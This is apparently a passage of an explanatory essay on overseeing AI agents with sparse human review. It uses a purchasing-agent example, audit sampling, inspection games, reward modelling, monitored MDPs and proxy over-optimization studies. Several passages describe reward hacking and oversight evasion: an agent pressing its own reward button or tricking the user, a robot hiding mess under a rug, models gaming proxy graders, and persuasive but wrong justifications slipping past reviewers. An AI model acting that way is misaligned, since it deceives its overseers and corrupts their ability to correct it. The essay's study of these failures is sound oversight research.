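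A larger sample can't correct this, because it reduces only sampling risk, which XRB defines as the risk that the conclusion from a sample differs from the one the auditor would reach by applying the *same procedure* to the entire population. The upper limit of 0.3% therefore applies only to bad orders that the manager would recognise. If the manager recognises one bad order in ten, a clean record of 1,000 reviews is compatible with 30,000 bad orders a year, and if the manager recognises none, the record sets no limit.

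The PCAOB is optimistic that planning, supervision and the proper conduct of an audit firm can make nonsampling risk negligible. An appendix to its standard gives a formula relating sample sizes to other sources of assurance, and the formula assumes this risk is negligible. That is an assumption even for a profession with long training and settled procedures. Textbook treatments of factory sampling make a similar simplification. *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes* leaves inspection error to a supplement on a website.

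The standards are stricter when the auditor knows that an item can't be examined, for instance because a document has disappeared. Under XRB's standard, an auditor who can apply neither the planned procedure nor a suitable alternative must count the item as a failure. PCAOB ordinarily requires the same in tests of controls. When testing for monetary errors, auditors following its standards first check whether treating the unexamined items as misstated would change their conclusion, and look for other evidence if it would. They must also consider why the items can't be examined, since a missing invoice may indicate fraud.

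This rule would be worth adopting for AI agents. Suppose the manager reviews 1,000 orders, approves 970 and cannot make sense of the other 30. If the manager leaves those 30 out or gives them the benefit of the doubt, the agent's reported record is perfect, whereas an auditor would record a failure rate of 3%, with an upper limit of about 4%. Training on the stricter ratings would also reward the agent for placing orders the manager can understand. The company would lose some good orders that are hard to explain, and that loss could become large if the agent came to know much more about purchasing than anyone on the staff. The rule also works only if the manager notices the problem, and a manager who would easily spot a missing invoice may still accept a justification that is persuasive but wrong.

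When auditors find a failure, XRB lets them dismiss it as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made them highly certain that it isn't representative of the remaining items. If several failures have something in common, such as a location or a type of transaction, the auditor may pull every item that shares the feature. Once the manager in the earlier example sees that the 20 or so overpayments all went to one supplier, he or she can find the other 20,000 or so by searching the company's records.

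### People change their behaviour when someone checks

A faulty valve has no interest in passing inspection, but a dishonest supplier does. Economists describe the difference with an *inspection game*. Let g be what the supplier gains by cheating, F the penalty if caught, and q the chance of getting caught. Cheating pays unless

qF > g

The chance of being caught, q, is the sampling rate multiplied by the chance that the examiner recognises the offence. With a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000 and perfect recognition, a penalty must exceed $100,000 to deter someone from stealing $100. If examiners recognise only half of the thefts they look at, the penalty must exceed $200,000.

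Inspection also costs money, so if suppliers were always honest, the inspector would save by not checking, and cheating would become profitable again. In equilibrium, the inspector checks with probability g/F, which makes the supplier indifferent between cheating and honesty, and the supplier keeps cheating just often enough to make checking worth its cost. An inspector who can commit in advance to a rate above g/F does better, because honesty is then the supplier's best choice. A program that randomly selects orders for review makes this commitment easier, because the manager doesn't decide each day whether reviews are worthwhile.

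The economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of more auditing in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a field experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build small roads with public money. Before construction began, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that the chance of a government audit had risen from the usual 4% or so to 100%. After construction, independent engineers dug samples from the roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveys provided local prices and wages. Olken used this data to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that with what the village said it had spent.

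About 28% of reported spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages where an audit was certain. The reduction justified the cost of the audits, but making an audit 25 times as likely removed less than a third of the missing money. One likely reason is that auditors mostly found procedural violations, which seldom led to serious punishment, so even a guaranteed audit left the chance of punishment far below 100%. Officials in audited villages were also more likely to give project jobs to their relatives, so some seem to have switched to a form of corruption that auditors were less likely to punish.

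Olken could see what the auditors missed because the engineers measured the roads separately and more thoroughly. A company could similarly have an outside specialist spend a week on each of a few orders the manager has reviewed. The company could then estimate how often the manager fails to recognise a bad order, provided that the specialist can recognise one.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

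The sampling arithmetic applies to AI agents unchanged, because it depends only on how the program selects orders, not on who or what made them. The inspection game applies less directly. An agent that aims only at predicted approval has no separate gain from cheating, so there is nothing to deter. The game becomes relevant if training has produced an agent with some other aim, but ratings alone would then be a weak deterrent. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and 1 in 1,000 orders is reviewed, the agent can expect to lose at most 0.001 of a point for a bad order. Retraining or replacing the agent after a failure is a heavier penalty, if its aim gives it a reason to avoid that.

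Auditors test conventional software lightly. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* allows a single test of each type of automated operation when the company has good control over changes to its systems, because a program treats like transactions alike until someone alters it. One test would not be enough for a learned agent, because two orders that look alike to the manager may differ in some detail that changes the agent's choice, and the predictor changes with new ratings.

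Auditors also have better evidence than the manager does. An auditor can compare a recorded debt with a letter from the customer who owes it, but much of what the manager sees about an order may come from the agent's own explanation of it. The PCAOB says sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence. Purchasing leaves invoices and delivery notes, but an agent that gives business advice may leave nothing for a reviewer to check except its own text.

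Auditors also know what counts as an error. XRB expects them to understand this clearly before they design the sample, and accounting rules supply most of that understanding. There are no comparable rules for approval. Two experienced managers could each spend an hour on the same contract and disagree about whether it was a good one, without either having made an identifiable mistake.

Finally, supervision reduces an auditor's mistakes only if the supervisor would notice what the auditor missed. A purchasing company can catch such mistakes in ordinary orders by having a senior buyer repeat some of the reviews. But if nobody at the company understands a contract well enough to judge it, the senior buyer may approve it for the same bad reasons as the first reviewer.

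## How can an agent learn from rare true feedback and a cheap stand-in?

The manager's 1,000 ratings a year have to train the purchasing agent as well as measure it. That is very little data for a learner that makes a million decisions. The agent has plenty of other information about each order, such as whether the goods arrived on time and whether the factory complained, and most of it helps predict the manager's rating. It is hard to learn from these signals without turning them into the goal.

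### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward for the results, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. It usually learns over many *episodes*, each a complete attempt at a task, such as playing a game or completing an order.

*Semi-supervised* reinforcement learning is ordinary reinforcement learning except that the agent sees its reward on only a few episodes, though its score still depends on all of them. Christiano described the problem in an informal essay. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems that he co-wrote, drew heavily on that essay.

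The problem has two main versions. With random labels, a program reveals the reward with a fixed probability, as the company's coin does. In the active version, the agent chooses the episodes on which it asks for its reward, and it should be economical with both requests and practice. Christiano suggested measuring the cost as

N + 1000F

where N is the number of episodes and F the number of times the agent gets feedback. An agent that needs 200,000 episodes and 100 ratings costs 300,000. One that learns from only 50,000 episodes but needs 1,000 ratings costs 1,050,000, so by this measure the slower learner is much cheaper. At the company's sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratings cost exactly as much as the episodes.

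The simplest approach is to ignore every episode without a visible reward, but this makes learning very slow. The purchasing agent would learn nothing from 999,000 orders a year. Amodei and colleagues list several ways to use these episodes. The most direct is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions where the real reward is hidden, giving them less weight where the model is unsure. The purchasing agent's approval predictor is such a model. The agent can improve it faster by asking about notable events, such as a supplier's first missed delivery.

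The agent can also learn how the world works from unrated orders, such as that a certain supplier's deliveries tend to be late. If the manager has rated a few late deliveries badly, the agent can then give lower scores to choices that lead to late deliveries.

The list also includes ways to save the principal's time that don't require rating individual decisions. The manager could supply facts about the orders as a whole, such as the share of invoices that normally contain an error. Or the manager could rate only a top-level agent, which sets quarterly targets and rewards the lower-level agents that place the orders. Amodei and colleagues note that the lower-level agents may fail to serve the top-level agent's goals, just as the top-level agent may fail to serve the human's.

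### The reward button

Christiano's example of an easily collected signal is a button that the user presses whenever the agent has done well. If the presses are the reward, an agent that understands the button has a reason to press it itself or trick the user into pressing it. Christiano wanted the reward to come instead from a careful evaluation of a few episodes. On the other episodes, the agent would use the button presses only as evidence of how a careful evaluation would turn out. Seizing the button would then only destroy a useful source of information, because presses predict a good evaluation only when the user makes them in response to good work.

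Amodei and colleagues make a similar argument about a cleaning robot whose real reward is a detailed human evaluation of the room. The robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" approximates that evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt is an easier approximation. It would also have to learn when each approximation is valid. A robot rewarded for the absence of visible dirt might sweep a mess under the rug. But if the real reward is the detailed evaluation, the robot should avoid this, because the user's reaction would no longer match the reward. Amodei and colleagues thought this might also encourage openness, because the robot gains from any easily obtained feedback that helps it predict the evaluation.

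This argument only works if the detailed evaluation includes looking under the rug. If it misses the mess too, hiding the mess still predicts a high reward, and the robot will learn to do it. The robot also needs evidence that hiding messes is bad, and a small sample of inspections may include hardly any hidden messes.

### Correcting many predictions with a few ratings

A few true ratings can correct the average of a million predicted ones. Suppose the company wants to know the average rating the manager would give this year's orders. The approval predictor's average over all 1,000,000 orders is 0.90, but its predictions may be too high. The manager's average on the 1,000 checked orders is 0.84. This average doesn't have that bias, but it depends on which orders the coin flips selected.

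Let Y be the manager's rating of an order and f the predicted rating. For any order, Y = f + (Y − f), so the averages satisfy

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

The program can compute the first term on the right from all the orders, because predictions are nearly free. The second term is the predictor's average error. Since the coin picks orders at random, the average error on the checked orders is a fair estimate of the average error on all of them. If the predictor's average on the checked orders is 0.91, the corrected estimate is

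0.90 + (0.84 − 0.91) = 0.83

The predictor's ratings are 0.07 too high. The result is slightly lower than the manager's own average of 0.84 because the orders picked by coin flip happened to have slightly above-average predicted ratings, and the formula corrects for that.

Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For an average, their 95% confidence interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus

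1.96 √(s²/n + t²/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the gaps between true and predicted ratings, n the number of checked orders, t the standard deviation of the predictions, and N the number of orders with only a prediction. With N near a million, the second term hardly matters. Suppose the manager's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the gaps have one of 0.08. The manager's 1,000 ratings alone would give a margin of about 0.012, and the corrected estimate has a margin of about 0.005. To get that precision without the predictor, the manager would need about 6,250 reviews. But if the gaps vary more than the ratings do, the predictor only adds noise, and the company should use the ratings alone.

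The method makes no assumption about how good the predictor is. In a separate test, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed that the intervals are valid, whereas an earlier method's intervals were valid only under very strong assumptions, such as a perfect prediction model.

The basic version needs the checked and unchecked orders to come from the same distribution, which the coin ensures. The predictor also must not have trained on the ratings used to correct it, because it would then look more accurate on those orders than it is elsewhere. The purchasing agent trains on every rating it gets, so the program should save each prediction before the manager's rating arrives and calculate the gap from that saved prediction.

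Researchers now use the same correction to evaluate language models, where human judgments are expensive and a second model's are cheap. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used judgments of chatbot comparisons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to help estimate an older model's win rates from few human votes. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 68.34% of comparisons. That is too low for its votes to replace human ones, but they can still make an estimate more precise if there are enough human votes to measure their bias.

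According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of this work assumes that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. If an evaluator uses those results to pick the comparisons that look most informative, the simple formula no longer applies and the estimate needs further adjustment.

The correction also doesn't identify which orders the predictor overrated. The company could calculate it for each supplier separately, but with 50 equally common suppliers, each would have only about 20 reviews and a margin of about 0.035. The formula treats the manager's rating as the truth, so it can't correct the manager's mistakes.

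### Learning from comparisons

Correcting an average does not change what the agent does, so the ratings also have to improve the predictor. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, another of Christiano's essays, proposes training an evaluator to predict human ratings and, in parallel, using it to train the main system. The essay uses the example of a system that answers questions. Engineers can reuse a database of good human answers for every new system, but ratings apply to the answers one particular system gave. As that system changes, it gives answers nobody has rated, so people have to keep supplying feedback.

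Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work in simulated robots and Atari video games. Their contractors watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A model then learned a reward for each moment of behaviour that would explain those choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

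exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

When A's total reward is higher by 2, the predicted probability that a contractor chooses A is 88%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices, while the agent learns to maximize the predicted reward.

The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On the robot tasks, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 comparisons. On seven Atari games, the results with 5,500 comparisons were mixed, though the agent learned a lot in most of the games. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. Learning from human preferences has since become a standard way to train chatbots.

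Two of the failures are relevant to rare checks. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of what mattered, and in the game Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. In the game Qbert, the agent never got past the first level when humans made the comparisons, although it eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when a program made them from the true score. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing to watch. If so, this is a small case of judgment error, and more comparisons of the same kind might not have fixed it.

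### When some rewards stay hidden

Most reinforcement learning theory uses *Markov decision processes*, which consist of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward that the agent always sees. In a *monitored* Markov decision process, a separate monitor decides whether the agent sees the reward. The agent still has to maximize the total reward, including the part it never sees, and it may have to give up some reward to see more. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent no longer observes any rewards, but its task is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The unreviewed purchasing orders likewise have rewards that the agent doesn't see but still has to maximize.

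A common way of exploring fails when rewards are hidden. Many agents are optimistic: they assume an action is excellent until they see a reward that shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes such an agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one further away. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. If it collects the small coin without pressing the button, it learns nothing and its estimate stays high. Both coins still look equally good, so the agent avoids the penalty and goes back to the closer, small coin forever.

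The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can only discover this by first pressing the button and taking the penalty. Parisi and colleagues solved the problem by regularly sending the agent to whatever it had tried least, and doing so less often as it gained experience. A purchasing agent that had to pay for the manager's time could similarly never ask. Random checks avoid this because a coin flip, rather than the agent, decides when the manager gives a rating.

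Some rewards may be impossible to observe. In an example from Kazemipour and colleagues, the agent can move up to reach some gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never see what happens on the left, so it can't learn from experience whether to go there. The researchers call such problems *unsolvable* and have the agent assume the worst about any reward it can never observe, so it takes the gold even if the treasure is on the left.

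The agent must distinguish rewards that nobody can observe from rewards it has not observed yet. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm separately tries to observe every reward that can be observed, and treats the rest pessimistically. They proved a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs, and it learned faster than an earlier algorithm on more than four dozen small test problems.

If nobody at the purchasing company could assess a certain kind of software contract, an agent with this rule would avoid such contracts. Like the auditors' rule for items they can't examine, this rule could make the company miss some good contracts. The agent could instead estimate the hidden ratings from similar orders. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) does this with a learned reward model, because an agent in a large environment can't observe the reward for every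 action in every situation. The agent may then find good contracts that the rule would have avoided, but it never sees their true ratings, so it can't correct a bad guess.

Kazemipour and colleagues also assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the correct reward or nothing. This assumption holds if a manager who can't judge a contract leaves it unrated, but not if the manager gives it 0.9 anyway.

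### Training against a proxy until it fails

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is the most direct recent test of rare expert feedback. Ye and Benton trained two language models on tasks with no objectively correct answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read proposals for AI safety research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment.

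A more capable Anthropic model acted as the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each output and scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy was a copy of the small model, set up to grade outputs as the expert would.

Ye and Benton first trained the small models directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 gradings. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. They treated these gains as the maximum and measured what share of them each method that relied less on the expert recovered, called the *performance gap recovered*. When they trained against an unmodified proxy, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell while the proxy's kept rising, an example of over-optimization. Even at its best point, this method recovered only 8% of the gap for stories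 and 39% for plans.

To do better, they repeated four steps:

1. Train the small model to get high scores from the proxy.
2. Stop when further training would no longer improve the expert's scores.
3. Have the expert critique a fresh batch of the small model's outputs.
4. Update the proxy with the critiques, and start again.

Some versions updated the proxy by changing its instructions. In these, the expert graded about 100 outputs after every 50 training steps, so that training could stop before much damage was done. Ye and Benton had found over-optimization difficult to reverse. Other versions updated the proxy by *fine-tuning*, which means further training of the model itself. Fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so updates at fixed intervals were enough. The main results were:

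| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Grading rules written from the critiques | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert gradings | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Sample gradings for each separate task | About 35%, with about 5,000 gradings | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning, smaller budgets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
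| Fine-tuning, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Better instructions helped the weaker model but did not help Haiku, whose unmodified proxy was already as good. Nearly all the gain from written grading rules came in the first round. Most of the expert's work in these versions went into checking for over-optimization and choosing between possible proxies. For the stories, writing each set of rules used only 10 critiques, while comparing the sets used 800 gradings.

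Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more data. With too few examples, it made the story proxy agree less with the expert. The story runs with written grading rules used about 3,000 gradings, which Ye and Benton describe as roughly 50 times fewer than the maximum, so the maximum must have been about 150,000. By that calculation, recovering 80% of the gap took about 7,500 gradings and recovering all of it about 50,000. This is a large reduction for a model that grades in minutes, but if each grading took the purchasing manager an hour, 7,500 would take seven and a half years.

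The written critiques mattered a great deal. When the story proxy learned only from the expert's scores, it began to fail within 200 training steps in every round, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuning budget. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the small model soon learned new ways to get high scores from it. A proxy that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that had both critiques and scores, on the same amount of data. The purchasing manager should probably write down why an order was bad, because a rating of 0.4 doesn't show whether the problem was the price, the supplier or the warranty terms.

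Ye and Benton found more evidence that feedback has to keep being collected as the system changes. They restarted the story model from scratch and trained it against proxies from different rounds. Training against the second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap, but training against the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the untrained model's stories, did not. This matches the Pong result from nine years earlier.

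### Random or chosen samples

Christiano's essay on efficient feedback recommended research on how to choose the most informative cases for an expert who has little time. Christiano and colleagues tested one method, which was to train several reward models at once and ask people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

Ye and Benton tried two selection rules. One chose the outputs whose grades varied most when the proxy graded them ten times. The other chose the outputs on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most, which required the expert to grade every candidate beforehand. Neither rule produced proxies that agreed with the expert more than those produced by random selection. Two sets of instructions written from the same critiques differed more than the selection rules did.

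This evidence is fairly narrow. Ye and Benton compared the rules only for proxies updated through their instructions, and such proxies can use only about five to ten critiques at a time. They measured how often the proxy agreed with the expert, but did not test which rule led to better results when training the small model. A fine-tuned predictor that learns from thousands of cases might still benefit from careful selection.

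Even so, the purchasing company would need a good reason to give up random checks, because the ratings they produce can both train the predictor and correct the average of its predictions. If the manager also has time for some hand-picked reviews, the program should record them separately.

### A stronger model as the expert

In Ye and Benton's experiment, the expert was much more capable than the models it graded, so it could judge what they wrote. They chose this to study cases where experts can evaluate any output but only have time for a few. The expert was also unusually convenient because it wrote a full critique every time and could grade thousands of outputs, although its scores for the same story varied by four or five points between gradings. Ye and Benton call this a simplification compared with real expert preferences. They also tested only two tasks and ran each method once or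 twice.

The expert's scores also defined success. Recovering 100% of the gap means that Opus 4.1 scored the small model's stories as highly as those of a model trained directly on Opus 4.1's scores. If Opus 4.1 overrated some kind of bad story, a small model that learned to write that kind of story could still recover the whole gap.

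## Can a learned predictor replace hours of human deliberation?

Ye and Benton's stand-in expert could grade thousands of stories, but a human expert who reads a contract, checks its figures and consults colleagues produces far fewer ratings. A *deliberated judgment* is a rating that someone reaches after long thought, research or discussion, and Christiano wanted agents to predict ratings of this kind. The non-profit research organisation Ought estimated in *Predicting Slow Judgments* that a single deliberated judgment could take five hours.

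At five hours each, the purchasing manager's 1,000 reviews would take 5,000 hours, or two to three people working full time for a year. Reviewing all 1,000,000 orders would take five million hours and need about 2,500 people. But if a predictor can learn from the 1,000 reviews how the manager would rate the other orders, the review time averages 18 seconds per order. The saving is real only if the predicted ratings are nearly as good as those reached through deliberation.

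### A ladder of labels

One thousand examples may be too few to learn from. Christiano's answer was a ladder of increasingly costly labels, in which most items carry only the cheap ones. The purchasing company could divide its 5,000 hours like this:

| Label | Orders that get it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty-second glance | 100,000 | 833 |
| Ten-minute check | 10,000 | 1,667 |
| Five-hour review | 500 | 2,500 |

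Every order that gets a full review also has the quicker ratings. The predictor uses these only as evidence of what the full review would conclude, like the presses of Christiano's reward button. From the 500 fully reviewed orders, it can learn when a glance is reliable. For example, it might learn that the manager spots a bad price in thirty seconds but needs hours to find a bad warranty.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) illustrates the difference between quick and deliberative judgments with online lectures. Viewers notice at once when a lecture is inaudible or off-topic, but one full of factual errors may seem useful until somebody spends hours tracking down the sources. A recommender that learns only from clicks and likes will therefore be good at filtering out inaudible or off-topic lectures but will keep recommending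 inaccurate ones.

### Distillation

Training a fast system to reproduce the results of a slow process is called *distillation*. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, used DeepMind's Go-playing program as a model for distillation. AlphaGo Zero has a fast network that suggests moves and another function that estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses both to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations. The fast network then trains to predict the move the search chose. Better suggestions make the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target to imitate.

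Christiano wanted to replace the search with something like "thinking longer". A system that answers questions could break a hard question into parts, answer each part, and combine the answers. A new version would then learn to give the combined answer directly. OpenAI described a variant in which the system first trains on small tasks, and people then split slightly larger tasks into pieces it can already handle.

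Repeated rounds were meant to raise the standard of judgment above what any person could reach alone. Suppose a first predictor matches the manager's five-hour judgments on questions such as whether a supplier is solvent. The manager now spends five hours on a major contract and hands twenty such questions to the predictor. Answering them by hand would have taken 100 hours, so the new judgment reflects 105 hours of work and costs five. If a second predictor learns to match judgments of that quality, the manager can hand it twenty larger questions, and the next judgment reflects

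5 + 20 × 105 = 2,105 hours

This arithmetic assumes that every question splits neatly into parts and that each predictor is as good as the judgments it imitates. If the predictor answers 98% of the smaller questions correctly and its mistakes are independent, all twenty answers will be right only about two times in three. The manager may catch some of the mistakes, but checking all the answers would use up the hours the predictor was supposed to save.

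One commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that somebody eventually wins each game of Go, which keeps the fast network from drifting away from reality. Another participant agreed that this makes AlphaGo Zero better grounded than the general scheme and more likely to be stable. Deliberation about a purchasing contract has no final score, so a mistake in one round can pass into the next.

AlphaGo Zero still searches during play instead of picking moves with the fast network alone, so it isn't really an example of a predictor replacing deliberation. It better supports the claim that a good predictor makes deliberation more productive.

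### The 2018 experiment

Evans and colleagues, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Ought, tried to test the first step of this programme, which is to predict people's slow judgments from a mixture of slow and fast ones. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, mostly volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities.

The volunteers answered with probabilities in two tasks. In the first, they made *Fermi estimates*, which are rough calculations from general knowledge, to answer questions such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They were not allowed to look anything up. In the second, they used a search engine to judge whether claims by American politicians and journalists were true.

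Each volunteer answered each question three times. For the Fermi estimates, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. For the political claims, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The "slow" judgments therefore took at most about four minutes for the Fermi estimates and eight for the political claims, far less than five hours.

The researchers then hid many of the slower answers from the learning algorithms, to imitate a budget that pays mostly for quick judgments. In the harshest version, only 3% of the question-and-person pairs kept their slow answer. The algorithms had to predict slow answers that the researchers had set aside for testing. The score was the mean squared error, so predicting 0.7 when the person said 0.9 costs 0.04. Some of the results were:

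| Method | Political claims, nothing hidden | Political claims, 3% kept | Fermi, nothing hidden | Fermi, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
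| Average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The best methods only modestly beat a program that always guesses 50%. With all the slow answers available, their error was about 10% lower than the program's on political claims and 29% lower on Fermi estimates. With 3% of the slow answers, their error was about 7% and 19% lower.

Removing nearly all the slow answers still left roughly two thirds of the improvement. This may be weaker support for the ladder of labels than it looks, because Evans and colleagues offer another explanation. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Quick answers can easily replace slow ones if people rarely change their minds when given a few more minutes.

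The researchers found two other problems. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, partly because half of the volunteers answered about five questions or fewer. The researchers couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of the volunteers were all equally accurate, so an algorithm that looks for people with similar strengths had little to find. The algorithms also couldn't use the content of the questions. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the language models the researchers tried memorized the small dataset.

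The last problem is the most serious for an approval predictor. The Bayesian regression pooled everyone's answers to the same question, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering. It therefore gives no information about a question that nobody has answered, and nearly all of the purchasing agent's orders raise such questions.

Predicting people's judgments is a different task from finding the truth, as the bottom row of the table shows. The method in that row was given the correct answer to every question and predicted the probability that people typically gave when that was the answer. On the Fermi estimates, the Bayesian regression still did better with nothing hidden, because other people's answers show how hard a question is and which way people tend to go wrong. A cruder method, which predicted that everyone would give the right answer with full confidence, did far worse than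 always guessing 50%.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably a poor test of the idea. They recommended tasks that require participants to do more research and give richer answers than a single probability, with more data from each person. They had also started a task in which researchers judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, a judgment much closer to approval, but too few people took part. The study therefore offers little evidence for or against amortizing deliberation, which means spreading the effort of deliberation over many decisions.

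### What language models changed

In 2018, an algorithm had to learn almost everything about a question from the few thousand examples in the dataset. A modern language model has already learned a good deal about whales, politicians and supplier contracts, so the labels mainly serve to specify the task.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) measured how well correct labels bring out a model's existing knowledge on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, a fairly small model, but the same number brought out most of the knowledge in the larger 70B version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten examples, though Mallen and Belrose warn that its earlier training may have made this test especially easy.

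The model may have seen the answers to exam questions, but no text on the internet contains the manager's opinion of next week's valves. Results on open-ended work are more mixed. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned graders needed thousands of examples, and GPT-5.2 disagreed with human votes on chatbots too often to replace them. Part of that disagreement may exist because the voters disagreed with each other. Most of them probably also voted quickly, so the comparison is a poor guide to how well a model would predict a verdict that took five hours.

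### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

In their main experiment, which addresses the budget problem, Mallen and Belrose priced a correct label at one imaginary dollar and an unreliable one at ten cents. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, produced the unreliable labels. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B first on those and then on the correct ones, using yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks such as choosing the sensible ending to a passage.

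The best way to spend the money depended on the size of the budget:

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that should be cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | About 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | About 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

A very small budget can't buy enough correct labels for the model to learn the task, so it is better spent on a larger number of cheap, poor ones. With a large budget, the cheap labels are a waste. In between, a mixture works best, with the cheap labels teaching the model roughly what to do and the correct ones then fixing what the cheap ones got wrong. Spending the whole $257 in the recommended proportions would buy about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, with about half of the money going to the correct ones.

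Putting two worked examples in the model's instructions raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at the $65 budget, even though the examples had cheap labels. Using the correct labels for the cases where the model was least certain raised accuracy only from 77% to 79% at $257, and barely raised it at the other budgets. This fits the earlier evidence that deliberately chosen cases rarely work much better than random ones.

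In these units, the purchasing company's 1,000 five-hour reviews cost $1,000, and a cheap label is a half-hour review. At that budget, Mallen and Belrose's results suggest spending nearly everything on full reviews. A larger model would probably need fewer labels, so full reviews would become the better choice at an even smaller budget. Both points count against the ladder in the earlier table, which spends half the money on glances and ten-minute checks.

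The comparison may still overstate the value of the weak labels. The small model that produced them was trained on 8,000 correct labels that the budget doesn't include. As a weak model trained on correct answers, it also makes different mistakes from a manager who glances at an order. Some bad orders look fine to almost anyone at a glance. Training the predictor on a hundred thousand glances would make it more confident in approving those orders, and only full reviews could correct it.

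### Forecasting an evaluation that may never happen

People can also be the predictors. In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, Gooen (2018) proposed that forecasters predict the results of a time-consuming evaluation, which a trusted judge then carries out on a few randomly selected items. In his example, the judge scores research papers, and each paper has a 10% chance of selection. A judge with 400 hours can then spend 40 hours on each of ten papers instead of 4 hours on each of 100.

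*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial of this idea. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for fact-checking non-fiction books, picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude about each after roughly 45 minutes of research. They didn't know which claims she would examine, so they had a reason to predict all of them carefully, as the purchasing agent does when it can't predict the coin flip.

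Nineteen forecasters interested in such experiments predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions well. Their combined forecast scored about as well as someone who is 70% confident in a yes-or-no prediction and turns out to be right. Her own first guesses, made in three minutes per claim, scored about as badly as someone who gives a 5% chance to an event that then happens. Paid online workers did no better than those first guesses, though nobody had told them whose judgment they were predicting.

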